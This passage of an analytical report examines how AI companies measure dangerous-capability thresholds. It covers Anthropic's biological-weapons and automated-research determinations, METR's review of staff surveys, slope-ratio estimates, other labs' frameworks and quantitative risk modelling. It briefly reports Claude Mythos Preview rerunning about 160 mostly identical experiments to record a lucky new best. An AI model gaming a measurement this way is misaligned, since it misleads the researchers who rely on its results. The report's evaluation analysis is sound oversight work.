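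*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the restricted version of the same generation, agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold. But the reviewers objected that the decision relied heavily on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated test did not draw out the model's full abilities, and estimated that the human participants in that test had received two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of the biological and chemical evidence, although outsiders had tested the model for other dangers.

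### What precaution can and cannot settle

A precautionary default makes the exact cutoff much less important for safety. Opus 4 had the same filters whether its true uplift was 2.5 or 3.1. It is reasonable to act before the evidence is conclusive, because a mistaken precaution causes some expense and inconvenience, while a mistaken release could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic found that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost.

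Some of the burden falls on users. Fable 5 passes biology questions that trigger its filters to an older model, and thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the range of affected questions as sometimes comically broad. The default also protects only where the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover those chats between May 2025 and April 2026, a lapse that a better estimate of uplift would not have prevented.

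A company's decision to apply safeguards gives outsiders only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose a company applies them whenever it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. An outsider who knows only that the safeguards are on cannot tell whether the company's estimate was 10% or 90%. Once the safeguards are on, the company also has less reason to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its card for Mythos Preview that it may go into less detail on this question when the necessary protections are already in place.

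That becomes a problem when the next set of safeguards is too expensive or difficult for one company. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, it wrote, its uncertainty made for a "weak external case", and it cited this as one of its reasons for no longer promising to meet the most demanding standards alone. Continuing to run trials after the safeguards are on, and letting independent experts see the results, would give other companies and governments more information than Anthropic's caution does, though it would not remove the uncertainty.

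## How has the threshold for automated AI research been measured?

Anthropic's trials of biological weapons risk compare people who use a model with people who do not. Its threshold for automated AI research requires the same comparison for a whole company, but nobody can run a copy of Anthropic without AI to compare it with. The company worries about a feedback loop in which models speed up AI research and the research produces better models that speed it up further, until Anthropic's methods of assessing risk can no longer keep up. Anthropic has published far more than OpenAI or Google DeepMind about how it looks for this loop, so most of the evidence comes from one company.

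### Five wordings in two years

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can "significantly advance" AI development |
| March 2025 | Lower level: a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: one that causes "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling |
| 24 February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
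| 2 April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a rate of progress double the rate expected without significant AI help |
| 8 July 2026 | As in April, but the rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped much |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced the February wording as a "working operationalization". Readers soon pointed out that it could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled on the progress of AI. It also changed the baseline from a historical period, 2018 to 2024, to the rate Anthropic would expect today if AI were not helping. Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance, but the policy's changelog mentions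 "some substantive changes".

The new baseline raised the question of whether AI should count as doubling the speed of progress if progress would have slowed by half without it but instead stayed at the same speed. In July Anthropic decided that it should not, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. It explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

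Three hypothetical cases show how much the wording matters. The table gives rates as multiples of the 2018–2024 average. In each case, AI is plausibly responsible for any speed-up.

| Case | Observed rate | Expected rate without AI | Fastest sustained rate before AI helped | February | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No | Yes | No |
| Extra compute does much of the work | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
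| Progress had been fast before | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The July test adds a second condition to the April test, so it can only be harder to meet. Anthropic also tightened the wording about the future. Since July, the trend has to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

### A ninefold year and an 81-fold year

Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate with effective compute. In its example, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. A doubled rate fits two such years of growth into one, so effective compute grows about 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold.

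The general formula for growth by a factor of G in one year is

rate relative to baseline = log G / log 9.

A year of 27-fold growth would be 1.5 times the baseline rate. This at least suggests a scale, on which each multiplication of effective compute by the same factor counts as an equal step. But the baseline of 9-fold growth a year is only an illustration. Anthropic's own 2024 estimates for compute, algorithms and improvements after initial training (4.2, 2.8 and 3) multiply to about 35, so a year at twice that rate would mean more than 1,000-fold growth.

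Doubling researchers' productivity would have a much smaller effect. In the example, half of a normal year's progress comes from extra compute, and researchers who work faster do not make chips arrive sooner. Even if the algorithmic gain rose from 3-fold to 9-fold, twice its usual rate, total growth for the year would be 3 × 9 = 27-fold, or 1.5 times the baseline rate. If compute still grew 3-fold, reaching 81-fold would take a 27-fold gain from algorithms, three times their usual rate.

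Doubling researchers' productivity probably would not even double the rate of algorithmic improvement, because they test their ideas on shared chips and tend to find the easier improvements first.

### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it was still using the 2025 threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. It had built a set of research tasks that such a researcher should be able to do, so that failing them would show a model was below the threshold. But Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks, and Anthropic wrote that they "no longer provide useful evidence" for that purpose.

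One task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic set the cutoff at a 100-fold speed-up. It estimated that a 200-fold speed-up would take an expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold one about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). With the standard scaffold, its best result was 190-fold, lower than its predecessor's 252-fold.

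The same model did either more than a week's work or slightly less than a day's, depending on the software around it. Converting the results to hours makes the gap look larger, because going from 200-fold to 300-fold multiplies the estimated work by five. These are also the best results from many attempts, so they depend partly on the number of attempts.

Other results were close to their cutoffs. On a second set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 against a cutoff of 0.6, which Anthropic acknowledged was subjective. The test for a lower level of autonomy was a set of 45 hard software problems. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24, just short of the 22.5 required, even though it had passed most of the tests for the higher level.

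With the tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16. Anthropic had some reason to ask, since several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. But it did not report asking the other eleven whether they had misread the question. If some of them had made the opposite mistake, correcting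 only the five would bias the total toward "unlikely".

The staff also estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. The lowest estimate means doing 1.3 days' work in a day, and the highest means doing eight. Some of the difference is probably real, because the survey covered people in quite different jobs.

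Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". As with biological weapons, it took a precaution without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold. It wrote the report on sabotage risks that its policy would have required if the model had.

### METR's review

Anthropic soon used the survey again, in its February risk report. The report came out under the new policy, which set the threshold at two years' progress in one year, but Anthropic still argued mainly that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

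METR examined that argument with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Its strongest objection, in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is to the choice of answers. The lowest available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, they would have had to choose the same answer as someone who thought the chance was zero, so a unanimous result could reflect anything from near-certainty to serious doubt. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

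The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's opening line told staff that it was a main input for deciding whether the threshold applied, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no sign in them of strong pressure on anyone. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question afterwards, and so found in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

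METR also doubted that staff can accurately judge how AI affects their work. In its 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned 16 experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason not to rely on self-reports.

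Another objection was that ruling out full replacement does not rule out the acceleration that the February threshold was about. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress could then speed up dramatically without the model fully replacing anyone.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of the model and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of research. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. By the time METR sent its review to Anthropic on 27 April, the company had assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review does not cover.

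### Putting every benchmark on one scale

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure the rate of progress directly. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmarks into one score. A simple average would not work, because companies rarely run every model on every benchmark, and a five-point gain means more on a hard test than on an easy one.

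The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores.

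Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 50, a hard one has a difficulty of 70, and a is 0.1 for both.

| Model's capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 12% |
| 60 | 73% | 27% |
| 70 | 88% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 95% |

A model that scores 73% on the easy test has an estimated capability of 60, and one that scores 50% on the hard test has an estimate of 70. The two can be compared, even though they have no test in common, because other models took both tests. The table also shows that the score on the easy test rises by only about one point between capabilities of 90 and 100, so a few lucky answers in that range could change the estimate a lot.

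Anthropic had this difficulty with Mythos Preview. Its version of the index covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but few of the benchmarks were hard enough for the model, so its score had wide error bars. Most of the benchmarks were internal, so outsiders can follow the method but cannot reproduce the numbers.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted the scores of its best models over time, chose a breakpoint, and fitted one straight line before it and another after it. The slope ratio is

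slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it.

A ratio of 2 would mean that the pace of progress had doubled. But the ratio can depend heavily on the breakpoint, which someone has to choose. For example, a company's best model might score 100 at the start, 110 after 12 months, 115 after 18, 118 after 21 and 126 after 24. For simplicity, the lines below run from the first score to the breakpoint and from the breakpoint to the last score.

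| Breakpoint | Points per month before | Points per month after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 18 months | 0.83 | 1.83 | 2.2 |
| 21 months | 0.86 | 2.67 | 3.1 |

All three ratios come from the same five models. The later the breakpoint, the more the ratio depends on the last model, whose score is the least certain.

Anthropic tried breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3, from just under the cutoff of 2 to more than twice it. It also acknowledged that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower the model's score. The ratio stayed fairly stable when the company left out families of benchmarks or groups of models. These checks support the finding that progress had sped up, but they do not show whether the ratio was above or below 2.

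Two months earlier, Anthropic's best estimate, in which it had little confidence, had been that progress was "relatively steady". Progress cannot yet be measured to within a factor of two if one new model can change the estimate from steady to possibly quadrupled.

### Why Anthropic decided the threshold was uncrossed

Anthropic did not dispute that progress had sped up. The threshold also requires that AI caused the speedup, and Anthropic argued that it had not. The company interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. This is the most direct evidence, and it is decisive if correct. It is also the hardest for the public to check, because Anthropic considers the details of the research too sensitive to publish, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

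The company also pointed out that the slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, which earlier models would have assisted, so it does not show how much Mythos Preview will speed up work on the next model. That is true, but it only rules out Mythos Preview as a cause of the slope. The April threshold concerns the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, so if earlier models had doubled that rate, the company would already have crossed the threshold.

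Anthropic staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. This figure is the geometric mean of answers that varied widely. Anthropic estimated that the model sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because progress also depends on compute. It wrote that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger than staff reported to double progress on its own.

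Anthropic did not publish the relationship between productivity and progress that it used, but the figures allow a rough reconstruction. Suppose progress is proportional to productivity raised to some power k, known as an elasticity. If it takes a 40-fold uplift to double progress, then

40^k = 2, so k = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19.

With k = 0.19, a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. With k = 0.5, the same survey result would give a factor of 4^0.5 = 2, which is exactly the cutoff.

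| Elasticity k | Effect of a fourfold uplift on progress | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 times | About 40-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | About 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4-fold |

The conclusion therefore depends at least as much on an unpublished figure as on the survey. That figure is very hard to measure, and it is likely to change if AI takes over tasks that now limit what faster researchers can achieve, such as choosing which experiments to run with limited compute.

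Other measures of output have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. With an elasticity of 0.19, even a true eightfold gain would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

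Anthropic's remaining argument was that early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview had proved overstated when investigated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. This is useful evidence, but the company acknowledged that it had mostly investigated positive claims. Its investigation would have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic said the main reason for its decision was a simpler judgement. The official in charge of the policy had talked to staff, watched how they used the model, and concluded that it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic gave examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, trying to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best.

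The staff survey was less helpful than before. Of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of being able to within three months. The total was 5 out of 18, compared with 5 out of 16 for Opus 4.6 before the follow-up conversations, even though Mythos Preview was clearly the stronger model. Anthropic did not follow up with anyone this time, but suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

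Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. That was probably correct, given the interviews and the model's evident weaknesses, but the slope ratio contributed little to the decision. Anthropic had described the ratio as a way to rule out danger, reasoning that AI cannot be speeding up progress if progress has not sped up. But progress may have stayed steady only because AI offset a slowdown. The July revision closed this gap by excluding AI contributions that only offset a slowdown.

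### The number, the cause and the comparison

A slope ratio of 2 could come from many situations. Suppose effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, twice the slope in Anthropic's example. The company bought chips faster than usual, so compute grew 9-fold instead of 3-fold, and algorithms also improved 9-fold instead of 3-fold. Half of the extra progress then comes from chips.

AI's contribution depends on how much algorithms would have improved without it. If they would have improved 3-fold, the usual amount, then the year without AI would have brought 9 × 3 = 27-fold growth, or 1.5 times the baseline rate, so AI made progress 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 times as fast. But if the company also hired many more researchers, who would have achieved a 6-fold improvement by themselves, then the year without AI would have brought 9 × 6 = 54-fold growth, or about 1.8 times the baseline rate, so AI made progress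 only about 1.1 times as fast.

The uncertainty in the number is the easiest to reduce, because harder benchmarks and a breakpoint fixed in advance would narrow the range. Separating the effect of AI from the effects of chips and staff requires the company's spending and hiring records and a theory of how much each factor contributes. Companies keep such records, so an auditor with access to them could at least narrow down the cause.

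The comparison with a world without AI is the hardest part. A company could take AI away from randomly chosen teams for a month and measure how much they slowed down, which would be more informative than a survey. But researchers who have reorganised their work around AI would probably do worse that month than if they had never had it. A month is also too short to show whether a promising idea would have led to a better model a year later.

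These problems have become more pressing as the models have improved. In its card for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to substituting for its researchers and had not crossed the threshold for acceleration. In its August risk report, Anthropic again found that the pace of its research had not doubled, but according to SiliconANGLE it wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment". By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports, and the company believed that AI was making its research significantly faster.

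The difference between "significantly faster" and "twice as fast" matters because an outside review of a heavily redacted report becomes compulsory only once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested a review anyway, but thezvi noted that it had not and recommended that it do so next time.

In its card for the next generation, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic still assessed the risk from automated research as low and placed the model "well below" its human researchers and engineers. In October, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. After six months of better access and more data, the range had moved but still included the cutoff, as the slope ratio's range had in April.

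### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it leads to new generations of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that speed.

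OpenAI defines its "High" level by productivity, which Anthropic deliberately excluded from its threshold. An assistant as useful as the researcher would double the researcher's output. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, so if their answers were accurate, the model might count as "High" under OpenAI's definition while remaining below Anthropic's threshold.

The "Critical" level is much more demanding than Anthropic's doubling. Using the growth rate in Anthropic's example, a year at five times the normal rate would multiply effective compute by 9^5, or about 59,000. Calendar time is easy to measure, but OpenAI would still have to decide what counts as a generation. A company can give a small improvement a new version number, or combine several large improvements in a single release.

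When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it concluded that the model had not reached "High". The tests in its system card included programming tasks, machine learning competitions, attempts to reproduce published research, and 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The last test was a good way to find realistic questions, since people at the company had needed the answers. But success on such problems is only indirect evidence of whether a model would have the same effect as giving every researcher an assistant, and the system card included no estimate of that effect.

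Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, like Anthropic's current policy, covers both acceleration and replacement. One level is reached when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The company tested its Gemini 2.5 models on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR that human experts have also attempted, and concluded that the models had reached neither level. A low score on tasks that take an expert about a day is good evidence that a model cannot replace a whole team. Once models do well on such tasks, as they did on Anthropic's, the score no longer helps to determine whether they have reached either level.

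## Can a limit on the probability or size of a catastrophe be checked?

Tests of a model's capabilities are a stand-in for mass death or enormous damage, the harms people fear. Some laws name those harms directly, and some researchers want companies to state the highest probability of them they will accept.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

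New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar concept, "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage. Before the governor signed the act, lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

These figures define which disasters a company must consider, but they do not limit the risk. California's law sets no maximum probability. A company might face a one-in-ten or a one-in-ten-million chance of a disaster that kills 60 people, and the law distinguishes the two only through the word "material".

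Officials can count the deaths and much of the damage after a disaster, but nobody can predict beforehand whether an attack would kill 40 people or 60. Predicting whether a model would be responsible is even harder. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with the legal "but for" test, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose criminals have a 2% chance of carrying out a billion-dollar attack this year without the model and a 2.5% chance with it. If the attack happens, the chance that the model made the difference is 0.5 / 2.5, or 20%. A court would probably find that the attack would have happened anyway, even though the model raised the risk by a quarter. "Materially contribute" may be a looser test, because a model could contribute a lot to an attack that would have succeeded without it, but a company would then have to decide how much help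 is material.

The single-incident rule also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model to steal $2 million from each of 1,000 firms, the total would be $2 billion, but perhaps no single incident would come near the limit.

OpenAI defines catastrophic harm differently in two documents that can apply to the same model. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explained in 2026 how OpenAI complies with these laws, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The older *Preparedness Framework* describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dollar figures differ by a factor of at least 100. Anthropic chose not to use a statutory figure in its own policy.

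### Proposals for a limit on probability

Koessler and colleagues give a general form for such a limit: a model must not raise the chance that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. They don't give values for X and Y. Regulators in other industries have chosen such values by looking at risks people already accept, such as driving, by copying another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied, but the limits available to copy for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

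Few regulators have tried a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators used company revenue to measure the benefits of aviation, calculated the ratio of those benefits to deaths, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

Someone also has to decide which risks to add together. An AI company that allowed itself a 0.1% yearly chance of each of ten kinds of disaster would be accepting a total yearly chance of about 1%. The estimate also depends on the baseline. If each company counts only the risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose, every company can say that it adds very little.

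*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, also leaves the percentages blank in its examples, but it is more specific about margins. For models that anyone can download, it suggests a capability threshold halfway to the level of a human expert, because the developer cannot withdraw such a model later. If the confidence interval for a model's uplift includes the intolerable level, it recommends that testers collect a larger sample before concluding that the model is below that level. This is a guard band, although "halfway" is a judgement rather than a calculation from known errors.

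*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written at the nonprofit SaferAI, proposes that each company commit to a "risk tolerance", ideally one set by regulators. Its example, offered as an illustration and not derived, is a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Even this loose limit would be hard to check against events. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 years without such damage to support a claim that the risk is within the limit, and companies replace their models within months. One attack would not disprove the claim either, since an event with a 10% yearly chance will sometimes happen in the first year.

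Campos and colleagues would therefore translate the tolerance into things a company can measure. For each level of dangerous ability, the company works out how effective its safeguards must be to keep the risk within the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1% per year and a model with a certain test score would pose a risk of 1% without safeguards. The safeguards must stop 90% of attacks. If the true risk is 9%, they must stop about 99%, and if it is 0.11%, only about 10%. The company can measure the test score and try to measure the safeguards, but the required level of safeguards depends on its estimate of the risk that a model with that score would pose without them.

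### Building a risk estimate

Analysts split a scenario into stages, much as nuclear engineers do. Experts then estimate the probability of each stage, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts make their estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and then estimate again. Each expert gives a best guess and a range.

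Test results can adjust these estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for this. Suppose the scenario is an attack on a power grid, and one stage is getting into the operator's network. Experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model is skilled enough to be a real help. They think attackers would get in 20% of the time with such help and 2% of the time without it, which makes the probability for this stage

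0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%.

The model then passes a hacking test. The experts believe that a skilled model would pass 90% of the time and an unskilled one 30% of the time, so the chance that the model is skilled rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%.

The probability for the stage rises to about 10%. The test result is a fact, but the 90% and 30% used to interpret it are judgements.

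Finally, the analysts multiply the estimates for all the stages. The table shows the effect on the result if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

| Stage | Best estimate | If three times too high | If three times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries this year | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| It gets into the operator's network | 10% | 3.3% | 30% |
| It reaches the control systems | 20% | 6.7% | 60% |
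| The blackout costs over $1 billion | 10% | 3.3% | 30% |
| **All four** | **0.06%** | **0.0007%** | **4.9%** |

If all four errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The best estimate is below a limit of 0.1%, but the true risk could be almost 50 times that limit or less than a hundredth of it.

Independent errors would partly cancel. If each factor of three is a 90% range and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 90% range of a factor of 9 either way, from about 0.007% to 0.54%, which still includes the limit. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because an expert who overrates AI at one stage will probably overrate it at the others.

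The calculation covers only the scenario the analysts thought of. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the classical methods assume people can identify most failures in advance. That assumption works reasonably well for a reactor with known parts, but a general-purpose AI system can fail, or help someone do harm, in far more ways than anyone can list. Jackson and colleagues also found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling.

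### What the experts answered

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), also from SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model estimates risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The models link these factors to scores on two hacking benchmarks, so a better score would change the estimated risk.

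The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because even that could require 50 estimates from each person per round. For the remaining scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Their estimates of quantities differed most when the AI was assumed to solve the hardest benchmark tasks. One expert, asked how much AI would raise a quantity, gave a figure that was a third of the level without AI.

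In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, so if all three were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human and simulated experts' actual estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

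In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the yearly chance that an individual or tiny group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The calculation runs from the number of people who might have the necessary skills to the number who might die. Righetti then asked what would change if AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and also helped attackers plan. Six subject experts and five highly rated forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures.

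The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger survey from 2025, with 46 experts and 22 forecasters. Its questions covered any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths and a different AI ability, which was matching the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

| Estimate of yearly risk | Without the AI ability | With it |
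|---|---|---|
| Righetti (90% range) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers, medians | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The central estimates are surprisingly close, and all rise five- to sevenfold. But Righetti's reviewers had read his estimates and reasoning first, which may have pulled their answers towards his, and the survey covered a broader range of events. The medians also hide a good deal of disagreement. For some inputs, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's.

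The ranges were wider for questions further from the laboratory. The reviewers' typical range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for the expected deaths. The relative change was also uncertain. Righetti's central estimate of expected deaths rose sevenfold, from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, while the median subject expert's rose by 40%, from 5,000 to 7,000.

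Most participants in the larger survey did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The median forecast therefore implied a risk of about 1.5%, before allowing for new safeguards. The median forecasts also suggested that safeguards could remove most of the increase. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the risk was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if companies prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

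Better evidence can narrow the disagreement. In a later exercise, forecasters saw the results of a randomised trial that measured how much language models improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak, and the estimates moved noticeably closer together. However, the forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts, which may have drawn the estimates together, and people can converge on a wrong answer.

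### Should companies have to name a number?

Murray and colleagues think that publishing numbers helps experts find out exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "low" may have in mind probabilities as different as one in 100 and one in a million. If they fill in the same table of stages, they may find they agree about the technology and disagree only about how many people would attempt an attack.

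A stated limit also shows how much risk a company has chosen to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that without one, a company sets its risk tolerance implicitly through its choice of safeguards, which makes that tolerance difficult for outsiders to question. Koessler and colleagues add that a company that sets the limit in advance cannot wait until it has seen the risk estimate to decide what is acceptable.

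In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five company policies from before April 2025 and found that none included a process for estimating any probabilities. They wrote in a personal capacity for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including dangers nobody has thought of, and to publish the figures even if these are guesses. Anthropic's policy at the time left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is a reason for a wide estimate, and that only a low estimate would justify leaving the risk out.

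Sceptics worry that people will treat the guess as a measurement. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds overall, warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". In the power-grid example, a company could bring an estimate of 0.2% under the 0.1% limit by lowering its estimate for each of the four stages by 16%, and no reviewer could prove any of the changes wrong. Honest experts can also reach vastly different conclusions, as Righetti notes two researchers did using similar models of nuclear terrorism.

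Waiting to see what happens doesn't settle such disputes quickly either. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Whether or not an attack occurred in that time, the outcome could not have shown that 50% was wrong.

To make manipulation harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate different stages, so that no single person can control the total. For now, they would have companies set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. A high estimate of risk might lead to further tests or a report to the board, but it would not automatically block a release.

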